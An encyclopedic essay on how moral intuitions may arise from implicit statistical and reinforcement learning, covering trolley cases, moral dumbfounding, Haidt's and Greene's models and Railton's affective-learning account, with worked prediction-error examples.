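# Moral intuitions as products of implicit statistical and reinforcement learning

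## Moral intuitions, test cases and the ways values are learned

A moral intuition is a moral judgment that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. For example, someone who hears that a nurse read a patient's diary aloud at a party may feel at once that the act was wrong, and think of reasons only later, if at all. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) gave the now-standard definition of a moral intuition as a moral judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad, without the person being aware of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn a conclusion. Moral reasoning, by contrast, has steps, and the reasoner is conscious of at least a few of them. Haidt counted intuition as a form of cognition, so he was not contrasting emotion with thought. People are conscious of the result of an intuition but not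 of the process that produced it.

The philosopher Peter Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, compares moral intuition with a native speaker's sense of grammar. English speakers hear that "a wooden old table" is slightly off, though most could not state the rule it breaks. They acquired that sense by implicit learning, which means picking up regularities from experience without intending to or being able to state them. Since the early 2010s, several psychologists and philosophers have argued that people acquire moral intuitions in a similar way, learning what to find wrong through the same processes by which animals and machines learn what to expect and what to value.

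Researchers turned to moral learning fairly late. In *Moral Learning*, Cushman, Kumar and Railton (2017) observed that research on the mechanisms of moral judgment had flourished for fifteen years and had overshadowed the question of how people learn them. *Universal moral grammar*, a rival theory that *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* discusses alongside the learning accounts, holds that people are born with a moral system and mostly don't learn it.

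Whether an intuition is inborn or learned affects how far anyone should trust it. An inborn aversion owes little to a person's own experience and suits, at best, the conditions in which it evolved. A learned aversion reflects what the person has lived through, so its quality depends on the quality of that experience. Railton, who thinks well of intuition, acknowledges that a child grows up in one family, at one place in one society, and learns from that skewed sample, prejudices included. He also thinks that different experience later on can undo this learning. The psychologist Joshua Greene (2017) is more wary. Decades of research have found intuitive judgments unreliable because they rest inflexibly on limited information, and Greene asks whether the discovery of sophisticated learning mechanisms behind them warrants optimism.

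### Three test cases

Much of the evidence comes from people's responses to short invented stories, three of which come up often. Two are trolley problems, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced in 1967 and 1976.

In *Switch*, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers on the track. A bystander can push a lever that sends it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one worker instead. In a typical sample, a strong majority say the bystander should push the lever and give the smaller loss of life as their reason.

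In *Footbridge*, the trolley is again heading for five workers, but the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a very large man. Pushing him off would kill him, but his body would stop the trolley. According to Railton's summary, a strong majority this time say no to pushing him.

The third story is Haidt's. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister traveling in France, decide to have sex once, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or they suggest that the two will suffer emotionally, which the story rules out. Many end up saying that they have no explanation but are still sure the two did wrong. Haidt and his colleagues use the term "moral dumbfounding" for holding to a moral verdict while admitting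 that one can't give a reason for it.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how 70,000 visitors to a popular website judged the trolley cases. Averaged over countries, 81 percent accepted the sacrifice in Switch and 51 percent accepted it in Footbridge, so the usual verdict against pushing needs some qualification. In a variant called Loop, the sidetrack rejoins the main line, and the trolley spares the five only because the lone worker's body stops it. There, 72 percent accepted the sacrifice. So acceptance fell by 9 points when the victim's body was what saved the others, and by a further 21 when the bystander also had to use bodily force. The visitors were volunteers, and the researchers estimated that a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages may not hold for whole populations. But the order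 held in all 42 countries, and a theory of moral intuition has to explain that order, more than any flat refusal to push.

People may have learned the shared order rather than been born with it. Awad and colleagues take it as a sign of basic cognitive processes rather than local norms, but learning is itself a basic cognitive process. Railton notes that people with similar hopes and fears, facing similar problems, could learn broadly similar intuitions anywhere. The size of the drop from Loop to Footbridge also differed considerably between countries, which suggests that culture has some influence on people's answers.

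In this research, a *deontological judgment* is a refusal to harm one person to save more, and a *consequentialist judgment* (many papers say "utilitarian") is an acceptance of that harm. The labels describe the answer, not the moral theory the person holds. The distinction matters because cost-benefit reasoning (choosing by comparing the visible good and bad outcomes of each option) can miss indirect harms and so lead to worse results than a simple rule would, as Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) explain in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*. Someone who cares only about consequences might therefore have good grounds to follow the rule. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, discuss two long-standing criticisms of trolley cases. The stories remove all uncertainty about what will happen, and they make the rule-following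 answer the same as doing nothing, so a "no" may express only a reluctance to act.

### Learning from patterns

Statistical learning is learning from how often and in what pattern things occur. In its best-known demonstration, published in 1996, Jenny Saffran and colleagues played eight-month-olds a monotone stream of syllables, made by stringing together four invented words, such as "gikoba" and "tokibu", in random order without pauses. Within a word, each syllable followed the one before it with a probability of 1. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could come next, so the probability dropped to 1/3. After two minutes, the infants could tell the words from three-syllable strings that straddled a boundary, though that drop was their only cue. Fló, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates*, found the same ability in babies one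 to four days old. The babies' brain activity synchronized with two-syllable units in a stream, and it also tracked patterns in the order of the speakers' voices when the syllables varied at random. Tamarins, rats, dogs and chicks also track such probabilities. Statistical learning requires neither an intention to learn nor awareness of having learned, and *Speech Stream Composition Affects Statistical Learning* includes this in its definition of the term. In the wide sense, statistical learning includes Bayesian inference, in which a learner revises the probability of competing hypotheses as examples come in. The philosopher Shaun Nichols has proposed that children work out the scope of moral rules in this way.

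### Learning from rewards

The infants in Saffran's study were not rewarded for finding the words. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, is learning what to do from rewards and punishments. Edward Thorndike, who studied how cats solve puzzles, stated its basic rule around 1900: animals repeat acts that lead to pleasant outcomes and drop those that lead to unpleasant ones.

Later experiments showed that animals learn from a reward only to the extent that it is unexpected. Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then added a new cue alongside it. The rats learned nothing about the new cue, even though the outcome reliably followed it. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, credit this effect, called blocking, with establishing *prediction error*, the difference between the reward expected and the reward received, as the main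 driver of learning. The old cue already fully predicted the outcome, so there was no prediction error from which the rats could learn about the new one.

In its simplest form the learning rule is one line:

V_new = V_old + rate × (reward − V_old)

V is the value the learner has stored for an act, the part in parentheses is the prediction error, and the rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error the learner adds to V. Suppose the stored value of an act is 1.3 and the act brings a reward of 2.0. The error is 0.7, so with a rate of 0.3 the learner adds 0.21 and the new value is 1.51. If the act brings 2.0 again, the error is only 0.49 and the value rises to about 1.66. If it brings nothing instead, the error is −1.51 and the value falls from 1.51 to about 1.06.

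The learner keeps only one number, with no record of separate occasions. This number is a running average that gives more weight to recent rewards. At a learning rate of 0.3, the latest reward has a weight of 30 percent, the one before it 21 percent, and the one before that about 15 percent.

This rule works when the reward comes straight after the act. Often it comes many steps later, and the learner then has to find out which of the earlier steps deserve credit. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto dealt with this in the 1980s with an algorithm called *temporal-difference learning*. Its trick is to treat the value of the next step as if it were itself a reward. The prediction error becomes

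reward + value of the next step − value of this step

Take a rat that must make three moves along a corridor to reach food worth 10. Every value starts at 0, the rate is 0.5, and only the last move brings food. The stored values then develop as follows:

| After run | First move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 3.13 | 6.88 | 9.38 |

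On the first run only the third move gains value, because only that move meets an unexpected reward. On the second run, the second move leads to a point from which the next move is already worth 5. This is better than expected, even though the rat has not yet eaten, so the second move gains 2.5. On the third run the first move gains value too. With enough runs all three values approach 10. (Modelers usually discount later rewards; with a reduction of 10 percent per step, the values would settle at 8.1, 9 and 10.) According to *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, the algorithm is based on the idea that if value rises suddenly and the rise was predictable, the learner had been undervaluing the earlier states.

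Brains appear to do something close to this. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the algorithm with recordings from macaque neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger already linked to reward. Between 55 and 80 percent of those neurons fired more at an unexpected reward, or at a cue that predicted a reward. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and it fell when an expected reward failed to come. Steinberg and colleagues later stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, and the rats learned the association between cue and reward that blocking normally prevents.

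Dudhabhate and Costa report, however, that many dopamine neurons do not show this pattern. They also report that in one brain region, dopamine rises steadily as an animal nears a reward it fully expects, which is inconsistent with the standard theory unless one adjusts how value grows near the goal. Researchers agree that brains learn from prediction errors, but they still dispute how much of what dopamine does can be explained by this one algorithm.

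### Habit, planning and reflex

Nothing in the table above refers to food. Once the rat has its three numbers, it can run the corridor using them alone. A learner that does this is *model-free*, meaning that it chooses by a stored value, called a *cached value*, without looking ahead to the outcome. Each cached value is attached to an act in a particular situation, so similar movements can have different values. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) gives the example that pushing a door has a good history and pushing a person has a bad one, though the arm movement may be much the same.

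A *model-based* learner chooses by using a model of the world to predict the likely outcomes of each act. Crockett describes the model as a decision tree, which the learner searches for the branch with the best outcome. Animals seem to have such models. Railton cites recordings from rats that have explored a maze. As a rat nears a junction, activity in its mental map of the maze traces one path ahead and then the other before the rat chooses.

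Searching a tree is slow and takes a lot of computation. An animal with four possible moves at each of ten steps faces more than a million sequences, while a model-free learner in the same place compares four numbers. The advantage of searching is flexibility. Suppose someone takes the food out of the corridor after all three values have reached 10. A model-based rat that learns of this has no reason to set out. A model-free rat has to run the corridor and find no food. Its first wasted run lowers the value of the third move to 5 and leaves the other two at 10. The second run lowers the value of the second move to 7.5. The value of the first move does not change until the third run, when it falls to 8.75.

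*Pavlovian* control is responding with a fixed reflex, such as approach or withdrawal, to something that predicts a good or bad outcome. An animal can learn what a tone predicts, but it doesn't learn the response that the prediction triggers. If the tone has come to signal a shock, the animal tends to stop moving. Crockett calls this sensible on the whole, since holding still is usually wise when some acts might bring harm. Pavlovian control requires the least computation of the three kinds of control. It is also the least flexible, because rewards can teach a model-free learner to prefer a different act but don't change the reflex.

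Crockett treats a choice as the combined result of all three systems, each of which "votes" for an act. The votes usually agree. Planning works best when the decision is simple enough to search through, and stored values and reflexes serve as shortcuts when it isn't.

### The devaluation test

Planning and habit often produce the same behavior, so watching an animal act sensibly does not show which is in control. The *devaluation test* distinguishes them by making a reward worthless and seeing whether the learner still works for it. An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then takes it out, lets it eat until it has no interest in food, and puts it straight back. If the rat connects the lever with food and no longer wants food, it should leave the lever alone. Under some conditions it does, but under others it keeps pressing. Its behavior then counts as habitual, because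 the cached value of pressing does not depend on whether the rat is hungry and so is still high. Railton notes that long training in an unchanging setting shifts control toward habit, which makes sense if habit takes less computation and, in such a setting, is no less accurate.

Railton gives a domestic example of the same thing. He always flips the light switch as he starts down his cellar stairs, and this has always been rewarded with light. One day the bulb burns out. He fetches a new one from the cupboard, heads down to replace the dead one, and flips the switch anyway. His model of the situation is accurate, since it led him to fetch the new bulb, but the old value of flipping the switch still triggers the action. If he could find no replacement and the cellar stayed dark for several weeks, the habit would fade after enough pointless flips, and he might start carrying a flashlight.

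Fiery Cushman and Crockett suggested in 2013 that the reluctance to push the man in Footbridge is partly a habit of this kind. Ayars (2016) restates the idea as a clash between the value people place on an outcome, saving five lives, and the negative value they place on an act, pushing a man off a bridge. Whether habit explains the judgment is disputed. *Moral learning* (2018), a handbook chapter, sorts the field into habit learning, statistical learning and affective attunement, and finds significant limitations in all three. *Attunement* is Railton's word for feelings that, through learning, have come to register what matters in a situation. The worth of learned intuitions is disputed too. Values learned from ordinary shoves and scoldings may not hold in a case as strange as Footbridge. A child who learns from praise and blame might be learning what is right, or only what other people approve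 of. It is also an open question whether putting an intuition into words improves it or only helps people defend it.

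## Haidt and Greene: intuitions as quick emotional reactions

The learning accounts developed partly in reply to an earlier view that moral intuitions are quick emotional reactions and that most moral reasoning comes too late to affect the verdict. Haidt's article and a brain-imaging study by Greene, both published in 2001, made that view prominent. Until then, most moral psychologists had followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and who cared more about their reasoning than their answers. Kohlberg held that feelings could enter into a moral judgment but that people decided by reasoning. Haidt objected that an interviewer who challenges every answer forces people to reason far more than they normally do, which makes moral judgment look more reasoned than it is.

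### The social intuitionist model

In Haidt's *social intuitionist model*, an intuition produces the judgment, and reasoning follows if the situation calls for it. Suppose Ann's friend complains that Robert treated her badly, and Ann disapproves of him at once. Some of Ann's disapproval comes directly from the friend, since people tend to adopt the judgments of those they like without needing an argument. If an acquaintance then defends Robert, Ann looks for arguments to support her existing judgment. These arguments may change the acquaintance's mind, but Haidt hypothesizes that they do so more by triggering a new feeling in him than by their logic.

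Haidt thought Ann might change her mind in private in two ways. She might reason her way to a different verdict, which he expected mainly when her first intuition is weak and she has attention to spare. Or she might imagine being in Robert's place and feel a second intuition that competes with the first. He thought both were rare, except perhaps among philosophers. So in this model, reasoning affects moral judgment mostly when one person offers it to another.

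Haidt drew much of his evidence from research outside morality. People evaluate words and faces as good or bad within a quarter of a second. Students with firm views on the death penalty accepted research that supported their side and criticized research that didn't. People who expected to discuss an issue with a partner shifted their stated opinions toward the partner's before the conversation began. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a later review, identifies a gap here, because most research on motivated reasoning concerns people's judgments about themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are, whereas moral judgments are usually about someone else.

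In a 1993 study, Haidt and two colleagues told Americans and Brazilians about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt but still usually called the acts wrong. Their expected discomfort at watching the acts predicted their verdicts better than their claims about harm did.

Findings of this kind rarely show whether the verdict or the reason came first. People who condemn abortion, for example, tend to believe that life begins at conception. A rationalist thinks the belief produces the verdict, but Haidt answered that a gut feeling against abortion could just as well produce the belief. One way around the problem is to look for cases in which people have a verdict but no reason.

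### The dumbfounding interviews

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, set out to create such cases. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, which quote the original manuscript, describe five tasks. One was Kohlberg's question about Heinz, which served as a comparison because it invites reasoning. Two were stories that the researchers wrote to be offensive but harmless: the one about Julie and Mark, and one about a woman who cooks and eats a piece of a donated body from the pathology lab where she works. The other two asked participants to drink juice into which the experimenter had dipped a sterilized cockroach, and to sign a paper selling him their soul for two dollars, with a note at the bottom that the contract was not binding. The experimenter argued against whatever position the participant took. After each task, participants rated how confused, irritated and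 confident they felt, and how far they had relied on gut feeling.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) report in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that the share of participants who said that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20 to 32 percent after the experimenter's counterarguments, leaving about two thirds unpersuaded. Participants admitted that they couldn't explain themselves, or fell back on declarations such as "It's just wrong," more often about Julie and Mark than about Heinz. Haidt told Sommers (2005) that some seemed flustered, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly said they had no explanation. In a follow-up, half the participants also had to do a task that took up some of their attention. This made dumbfounding more common but didn't change the verdicts, as one would expect if people reach a verdict by one process and find reasons for it by another.

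For almost two decades this was nearly all the evidence. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just wrong?* that it came from a single study of 30 people, which no peer-reviewed journal had published. Royzman and colleagues argued that most people have a good reason to condemn Julie and Mark, because they don't believe the story. The 24 students they asked about its details largely accepted that the siblings would keep their secret but tended to doubt that the act would do no harm. An interviewer who keeps repeating that nobody was harmed is in effect asking such a student to stop mentioning her actual reason, and a polite student will comply. In a second study, participants showed all the signs of dumbfounding but later took them back. In a third, the researchers counted people as dumbfounded only if they accepted that the act was harmless and held no other principle against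 it, such as a plain rule against incest. One participant, or 1.9 percent of the sample, met the full definition.

That test may have been too strict. It excluded people who endorsed a reason the researchers offered them, but people can recognize a reason on a list without having had it in mind. McHugh and colleagues estimated the test's rate of false exclusions at 50 percent. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) found dumbfounding in 20 percent of one sample and 16 percent of another, or 32 and 24 percent if bare declarations count. The 2023 studies also found it in China, in India and in a mainly Middle Eastern and North African sample. In the Indian sample and the mainly Middle Eastern and North African one, more people lacked a reason for their judgment about Footbridge than for their judgment about the siblings.

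Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real, but to affect far fewer than two thirds of people. It also proves less about emotion than Haidt's model suggests. A native speaker can correctly sense that "a wooden old table" is wrong without being able to say why, and without having an emotional reaction to it. People may likewise be responding to something in the siblings' story that they can't put into words. Railton thinks they sense, correctly, that Julie and Mark took a reckless risk with their relationship. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that villagers in Madagascar also struggle to explain why incest is catastrophic, and offer many answers without being satisfied by any of them. Astuti and Bloch suggest that no single reason is enough because incest seems to the villagers to threaten the whole system of kinship, and with it the idea that there are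 any rules at all.

### Greene's dual-process theory

Greene started from the trolley cases, where philosophers had not found a principle that fits people's answers. The obvious candidate, a rule against using a person as a means, fails because most people accept doing so in Loop. Greene (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, proposed that the difference between Switch and Footbridge is emotional. The thought of pushing a man to his death triggers an immediate negative reaction, and the thought of pushing a lever triggers a much weaker one. Slower reasoning about the number of lives favors the sacrifice in both cases. That reasoning meets little emotional resistance in Switch, but in Footbridge the negative reaction is strong enough to override it for many people.

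Greene's theory gives private reasoning a bigger role than Haidt's model does. According to a comparison that Greene co-wrote, quoted in *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, Haidt expects people to reason their way to a verdict only rarely, while Greene's theory allows that reasoning about consequences may be a ubiquitous part of moral common sense.

In the 2001 study, 18 undergraduates, in two groups of nine, each answered 60 dilemmas in a brain scanner. The researchers classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and if it did more than redirect an existing threat. Footbridge fits this definition, and so does killing one person for organs that would save five. Switch doesn't, because the bystander only redirects the trolley. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that earlier studies had linked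 with emotion, including the medial frontal gyrus and the posterior cingulate, and less in areas linked with working memory. Activity in the working-memory areas was similar for impersonal moral dilemmas and for questions with no moral content, such as whether to take a bus or a train.

Brain activity of this kind could accompany a judgment without influencing it, so Greene also looked at response times. If people have to overcome an emotional reaction against a personal harm before approving of it, they should take longer to approve, and in the second group they did. The delay appeared even when most participants approved, as they did of smothering a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding and killing everyone in hiding. But a 2009 reanalysis by Jonathan McGuire and colleagues undermined this evidence. It found that the difference in response times came from a few dilemmas in which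 nearly everyone quickly rejected a harm with little justification, and that the difference disappeared without them.

Better evidence for a competition came later. In 2004, Greene, Nystrom and colleagues reported in *The Neural Bases of Cognitive Conflict and Control in Moral Judgment* that difficult dilemmas engage brain areas associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control when the consequentialist answer requires a personal harm. In 2008, Greene and colleagues had students judge such dilemmas while watching for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. The extra task slowed consequentialist judgments by about three quarters of a second and had no such effect on deontological ones, which suggests that only the consequentialist answer depended on effortful thought. Consequentialist answers did not become rarer, so the students apparently still finished the reasoning, only slightly later.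 Time pressure did change the answers in a 2014 study described in *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*. Hurried participants accepted a sacrifice less often than others when it saved few people, but just as often when it saved many.

Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) studied people whose emotional reaction to causing harm should be weak. Six patients had damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the lower forehead that helps bring feelings into decisions. The researchers compared them with healthy people and with patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain. In one dilemma, a terrorist will kill everyone unless the participant kills a fellow hostage, in which case the participant and eight children can escape. The six patients accepted harms like this more often than either comparison group. They answered impersonal dilemmas much as others did,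 and they rejected personal harms that served only selfish ends, so the damage had not made them indifferent to killing in general. The sample is small, but the result fits the theory well, since the theory predicts that people who feel less aversion to an act will judge it more by the number of lives it saves.

In 2009, Greene and colleagues tested what triggers the emotional reaction to Footbridge by varying the case. About three in ten participants approved of pushing the man by hand, and about the same share approved of pushing him with a pole, so touching him made little difference. About six in ten approved if the bystander instead flipped a switch that dropped him through a trapdoor, whether the switch was beside the man or far away. Approval depended on *personal force*, meaning that the bystander's own muscles supply the force that hits the victim. But personal force mattered only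 when the plan required the man's death. In another version, about eight in ten approved when the bystander had to run along a narrow bridge to reach a switch that would save the five, and knocked the man off on the way.

### From the alarm to distrust of intuition

None of these experiments shows that anyone's verdict is wrong. Greene's 2001 paper presents its conclusion as descriptive, and Haidt's article includes a similar caveat. But the philosopher Peter Singer drew a skeptical conclusion from such findings in 2005, and Greene argued for one in his later work. If people refuse to push the man because muscular force triggers an emotional alarm, their refusal depends on something that few would defend as morally important. In Greene's illustration, a friend who called from the bridge for advice would not expect the answer to depend on whether he plans to use his hands or a switch.

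Singer added an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history people could hurt each other only at close range, so natural selection could have produced an aversion to close-range violence but not to pulling levers. On this account, the horror of pushing reflects how people used to kill and gives no information about whether pushing is wrong. The reasons people offer cannot save the intuition either if, as Haidt argued, people usually find those reasons afterwards. Greene extended this suspicion to philosophy, suggesting that theories of rights and duties are largely elaborate rationalizations of such emotional reactions. On this view, we can still rely on the reasoning that five deaths are worse than one.

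The argument is strongest against people's tendency to judge pushing someone worse than dropping them through a trapdoor, which is hard to justify once one notices it. Even there, it assumes that muscular force is morally irrelevant, which is a moral judgment that brain scans cannot establish. The argument is weaker against the rest of people's response, because they also react to whether the victim's death is part of the plan, and many philosophers think this matters.

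### Two processes with the wrong labels

Cushman agrees with Greene that two processes are at work, but he joins the theory's critics in rejecting "emotion" and "cognition" as names for them. Knowing that five is more than one moves a bystander to push the man only if the bystander also wants the five to live. David Hume made the same point about harmful acts, and Haidt cites it in favor of intuition. Reason can establish that an act will kill many innocent people, but that knowledge deters only someone who cares about them. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, likewise describes the weighing of lives as affective. He cites a 2014 imaging study that linked the immediate reaction against pushing to the amygdala, and the weighing of that reaction against the lives saved to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This also complicates the result from Koenigs's patients, who may still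 have had the immediate reaction but been unable to give it weight in the decision.

The alarm requires a good deal of information. Most people accept the death of the man knocked off the narrow bridge but reject the death of the man in Footbridge, even though both die from the same kind of bodily force. To treat the two cases differently, the process behind the alarm has to represent who supplies the force and whether the plan depends on the victim's death, which a simple reflex against violence could not do. Greene at first suggested that the reaction to personal harm had an innate basis specific to morality, but he now thinks, following Cushman and Crockett, that people mostly learn it.

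## Railton: intuitions as the work of a learning affective system

Haidt and the early Greene traced moral intuitions to fast, automatic emotional reactions. Railton agrees that intuitions come from the affective system, the part of the mind that produces feelings and evaluations, but he thinks they misunderstood that system. His *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014) cites neuroscience research suggesting that affect is a flexible learning system. It represents how good or bad things are in many respects at once, revises those evaluations with experience, and uses them to guide decisions. Railton develops the idea in *Moral Learning* (2017). Others had proposed something similar before him, and *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* credits James Woodward and John Allman with arguing in 2007 and 2008 that moral intuitions come from sophisticated learning.

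Greene retells an extended example from the 2014 paper. A lawyer defending a client in a murder trial has presented overwhelmingly strong evidence, but she senses that she isn't reaching the jury. She is known for her detached, meticulous style, but a feeling that she has to abandon it grows more insistent until she gives in. She looks the jurors in the eye one by one, tells them plainly what she believes, and wins the case.

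Her intuition builds up slowly and goes against her habits, so it doesn't fit the description of an automatic reaction. It couldn't be innate either, since nobody is born with a feel for juries. She also goes back and forth between the feeling and her conscious reasoning before she acts, rather than simply obeying the feeling. The story illustrates what Railton thinks an intuition can be, but it is weak evidence because he invented the verdict along with the hunch. If the jury had convicted, the same hunch would look like a loss of nerve.

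Railton argues that moral intuitions come from an affective system, shared by mammals, that learns what is valuable, how risky it is, and whom or what to rely on. On his account, people experience the results of this learning as feelings, without access to the processing behind them. A feeling that an act is wrong can therefore contain information that the person can't put into words.

### How the affective system learns

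Much of the evidence that affect learns in this way comes from other animals. When a rat that has explored a maze rests or sleeps, its mental map of the maze becomes active again. In the recordings Railton cites, this activity runs along routes in both familiar directions and directions the rat has never taken. It concentrates on the parts of the maze the rat has visited least, and it traces shortcuts the rat has never used. If the rat were only strengthening its habits, we would expect it to replay its most frequent routes. No food or new cue prompts this activity, so Railton concludes that mammals are motivated to explore possibilities for their own sake.

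Railton then turns to foraging, because a map of a maze doesn't show which places are worth visiting. To forage well, an animal has to weigh how much energy it needs, how far away the food is, how likely it is to find any, and how quickly a patch runs out. It also has to decide when to leave a patch it knows and look for a better one. Since the 1970s, ethologists have observed that animals come close to the best possible strategy.

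Recordings from single neurons in monkeys and other foraging mammals suggest that the brain tracks risk and reward separately, then combines them to compare options. Behaviorists and neoclassical economists thought that nobody could separate the two even in principle, because we can observe only the animal's choice.

An animal that stores the probability and size of a reward separately can adjust quickly when one of them changes. Suppose one tree has 10 ripe fruits on 50 percent of the animal's visits, and another has 6 on 90 percent. The second tree is slightly better, with an average yield of 5.4 against 5. If the animal learns that the first tree now has fruit 60 percent of the time, it can update that figure, calculate a new average of 6, and switch trees. A model-free learner that had stored only the average of 5 would have to visit the first tree several more times before its stored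 value rose above 5.4.

The evidence about humans is less direct because, as Railton acknowledges, researchers don't have the neuron-by-neuron recordings from people that they have from monkeys. He relies on the similarity of the brain structures involved, scans consistent with similar processing, and experiments in which people do nearly as well as possible at simulated foraging. He also cites evidence that the brain produces prediction errors about money and other people's trustworthiness, as well as about food. This matters for his argument because a system that could learn only about food would be of little use in moral judgment.

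Moral judgment also requires people to register what happens to others. Railton thinks they do this by empathic simulation, reproducing in themselves something of what another person feels. Brain-imaging studies by Jean Decety and others found that similar, though not identical, parts of the affective system become active when someone gets a mild electric shock, imagines getting one, or watches or imagines another person getting one. People seem to simulate mainly the unpleasantness of the pain, not its sensory details.

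Railton emphasizes the timing of people's responses to another person's pain, because someone who is merely upset by it could deal with that by walking away. Something like distress appears within 60 to 400 milliseconds of seeing a person in pain, but in most adults, responses associated with taking the other's perspective soon follow, at about 330 to 420 milliseconds. People differ in how far they get beyond the distress, and those who are more prone to distress than to concern for the sufferer are more likely to withdraw when helping is burdensome.

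If moral learning depends on simulating feelings, people who simulate them poorly should have trouble learning how to behave. R. J. R. Blair has argued that this is true of people with psychopathic traits, who have specific difficulty learning from unpleasant experiences. They fail to foresee harm to themselves as well as to others, and Railton suggests that psychopathy may be more of a learning disorder than anyone now realizes. Similarly, dementia that affects the front of the brain can sharply reduce people's moral sensitivity and prudence, even though their beliefs about right and wrong stay the same. Haidt could accept all this as evidence that moral conduct depends on feeling. It favors Railton only to the extent that their deficit is in learning, and Blair's work is better evidence of that than the dementia cases are.

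### Feelings that people cannot explain

Railton describes an intuition as how the output of a complex model reaches consciousness. A single impression, such as that a plan looks shaky or a remark sounds wrong, may sum up many considerations. He thinks of the model as a network with many layers, and people can introspect only the top ones, which connect with language and conscious thought. This is why people can hear that a sentence is odd without knowing the rule it breaks, and why an act can still feel wrong after someone has given a plausible argument for it.

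Children provide some independent support, because they often know more than they can say. In the false-belief task, a child must predict where a character will look for an object that someone moved while the character was away. Children can grasp the answer implicitly months or even years before they can state it. The expectations that guide a child's movements are also much more accurate than the child's explanations of how objects move.

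Railton uses the same contrast to answer the psychologists who have documented errors in intuitive judgment. In much of their research, people responded to word problems. When other researchers redesigned some of the classic experiments so that participants could learn from feedback, some of the errors disappeared.

This answer creates a difficulty for Railton. Footbridge and the story of Julie and Mark are also word problems, and nobody gets feedback on them. If people judge probability especially badly in written problems, he needs a reason to think they judge right and wrong better in them. His reason is that people who hear such a story spontaneously simulate the situation, using what they have learned in real ones. Imaging studies support the claim that people do this, but they don't establish that the simulation is accurate when nobody has ever been in the situation.

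In Railton's terms, the lawyer's feelings have become attuned to juries. The philosopher Wayne Wu uses "attunement" slightly differently in *Attunement and Reason*, where he defines it as an agent's readiness to attend to something. Wu thinks that many philosophical claims about good people perceiving moral features that others miss are really about attention. For example, two passengers on a bus may both see an old man struggling to stay on his feet, but only one attends to him as someone who needs a seat.

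Wu builds on Donald Davidson's point that someone who has a reason to visit a rich aunt may visit her, but not for that reason. Davidson concluded that people act for a reason only if the reason causes the act. Wu adds that people have to attend to a reason in order to act on it, and that attunement is the mental bias that makes them ready to attend to some reasons over others.

Wu uses this to explain John McDowell's idea that in a virtuous person, the reasons against doing the right thing are "silenced" rather than outweighed. For example, if three people each find a wallet full of cash, the virtuous one returns it and doesn't experience the cash as a reason to do anything else. The continent one is tempted but returns it anyway, and the incontinent one gives in. Wu explains the differences between them by what each is attuned to.

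Wu compares practically wise people to doctors, whose knowledge of how health and disease work prepares them to pick up the gist of a case. Practically wise people, Wu thinks, are similarly ready to pick up the moral gist of a situation. Railton emphasizes learned feelings, while Wu emphasizes knowledge and attention, but the two accounts are compatible because feelings could help direct a person's attention, as when the lawyer's unease made her look at the jurors.

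### Hume and the innate moral faculty

Haidt's supporters and Railton both trace their views to David Hume. Royzman and colleagues point out that many people have taken the reactions to Julie and Mark to vindicate Hume's view that moral judgments arise directly from feelings and are not deduced from principles. Railton is more interested in Hume's account of how feelings come to fit the world.

Hume asked how people get from particular, fleeting sensations to general beliefs about causes or virtue. Innate ideas, the traditional answer, don't solve the problem, because an innate idea can be wrong. Even someone born with a correct general rule would need a further rule to recognize the cases it covers, then another to apply that one, and so on. Hume answered that the imagination extends familiar patterns to new cases, and that experience then corrects the resulting expectations. Sympathy does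 something similar for values. It gives people a sense of what others feel, and of what they themselves may feel in the future, so they come to approve of acts and character traits that benefit people generally. Railton regards reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference as modern successors to this theory.

Railton makes a version of Hume's point against the idea of an inborn moral system. A child born with a rule against deliberately harming others could not follow it until she had learned from experience what counts as harm and how to tell deliberate harm from accidental harm. In learning this, she would already be sorting people's behavior along moral lines. Railton suspects that general-purpose learning can then do the rest, and he supports this with studies of how infants respond to helpful and harmful behavior. He also sees a glimpse of what such learning can achieve in artificial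 neural networks, which have used fairly generic learning methods to solve problems that researchers once thought required a great deal of built-in expertise.

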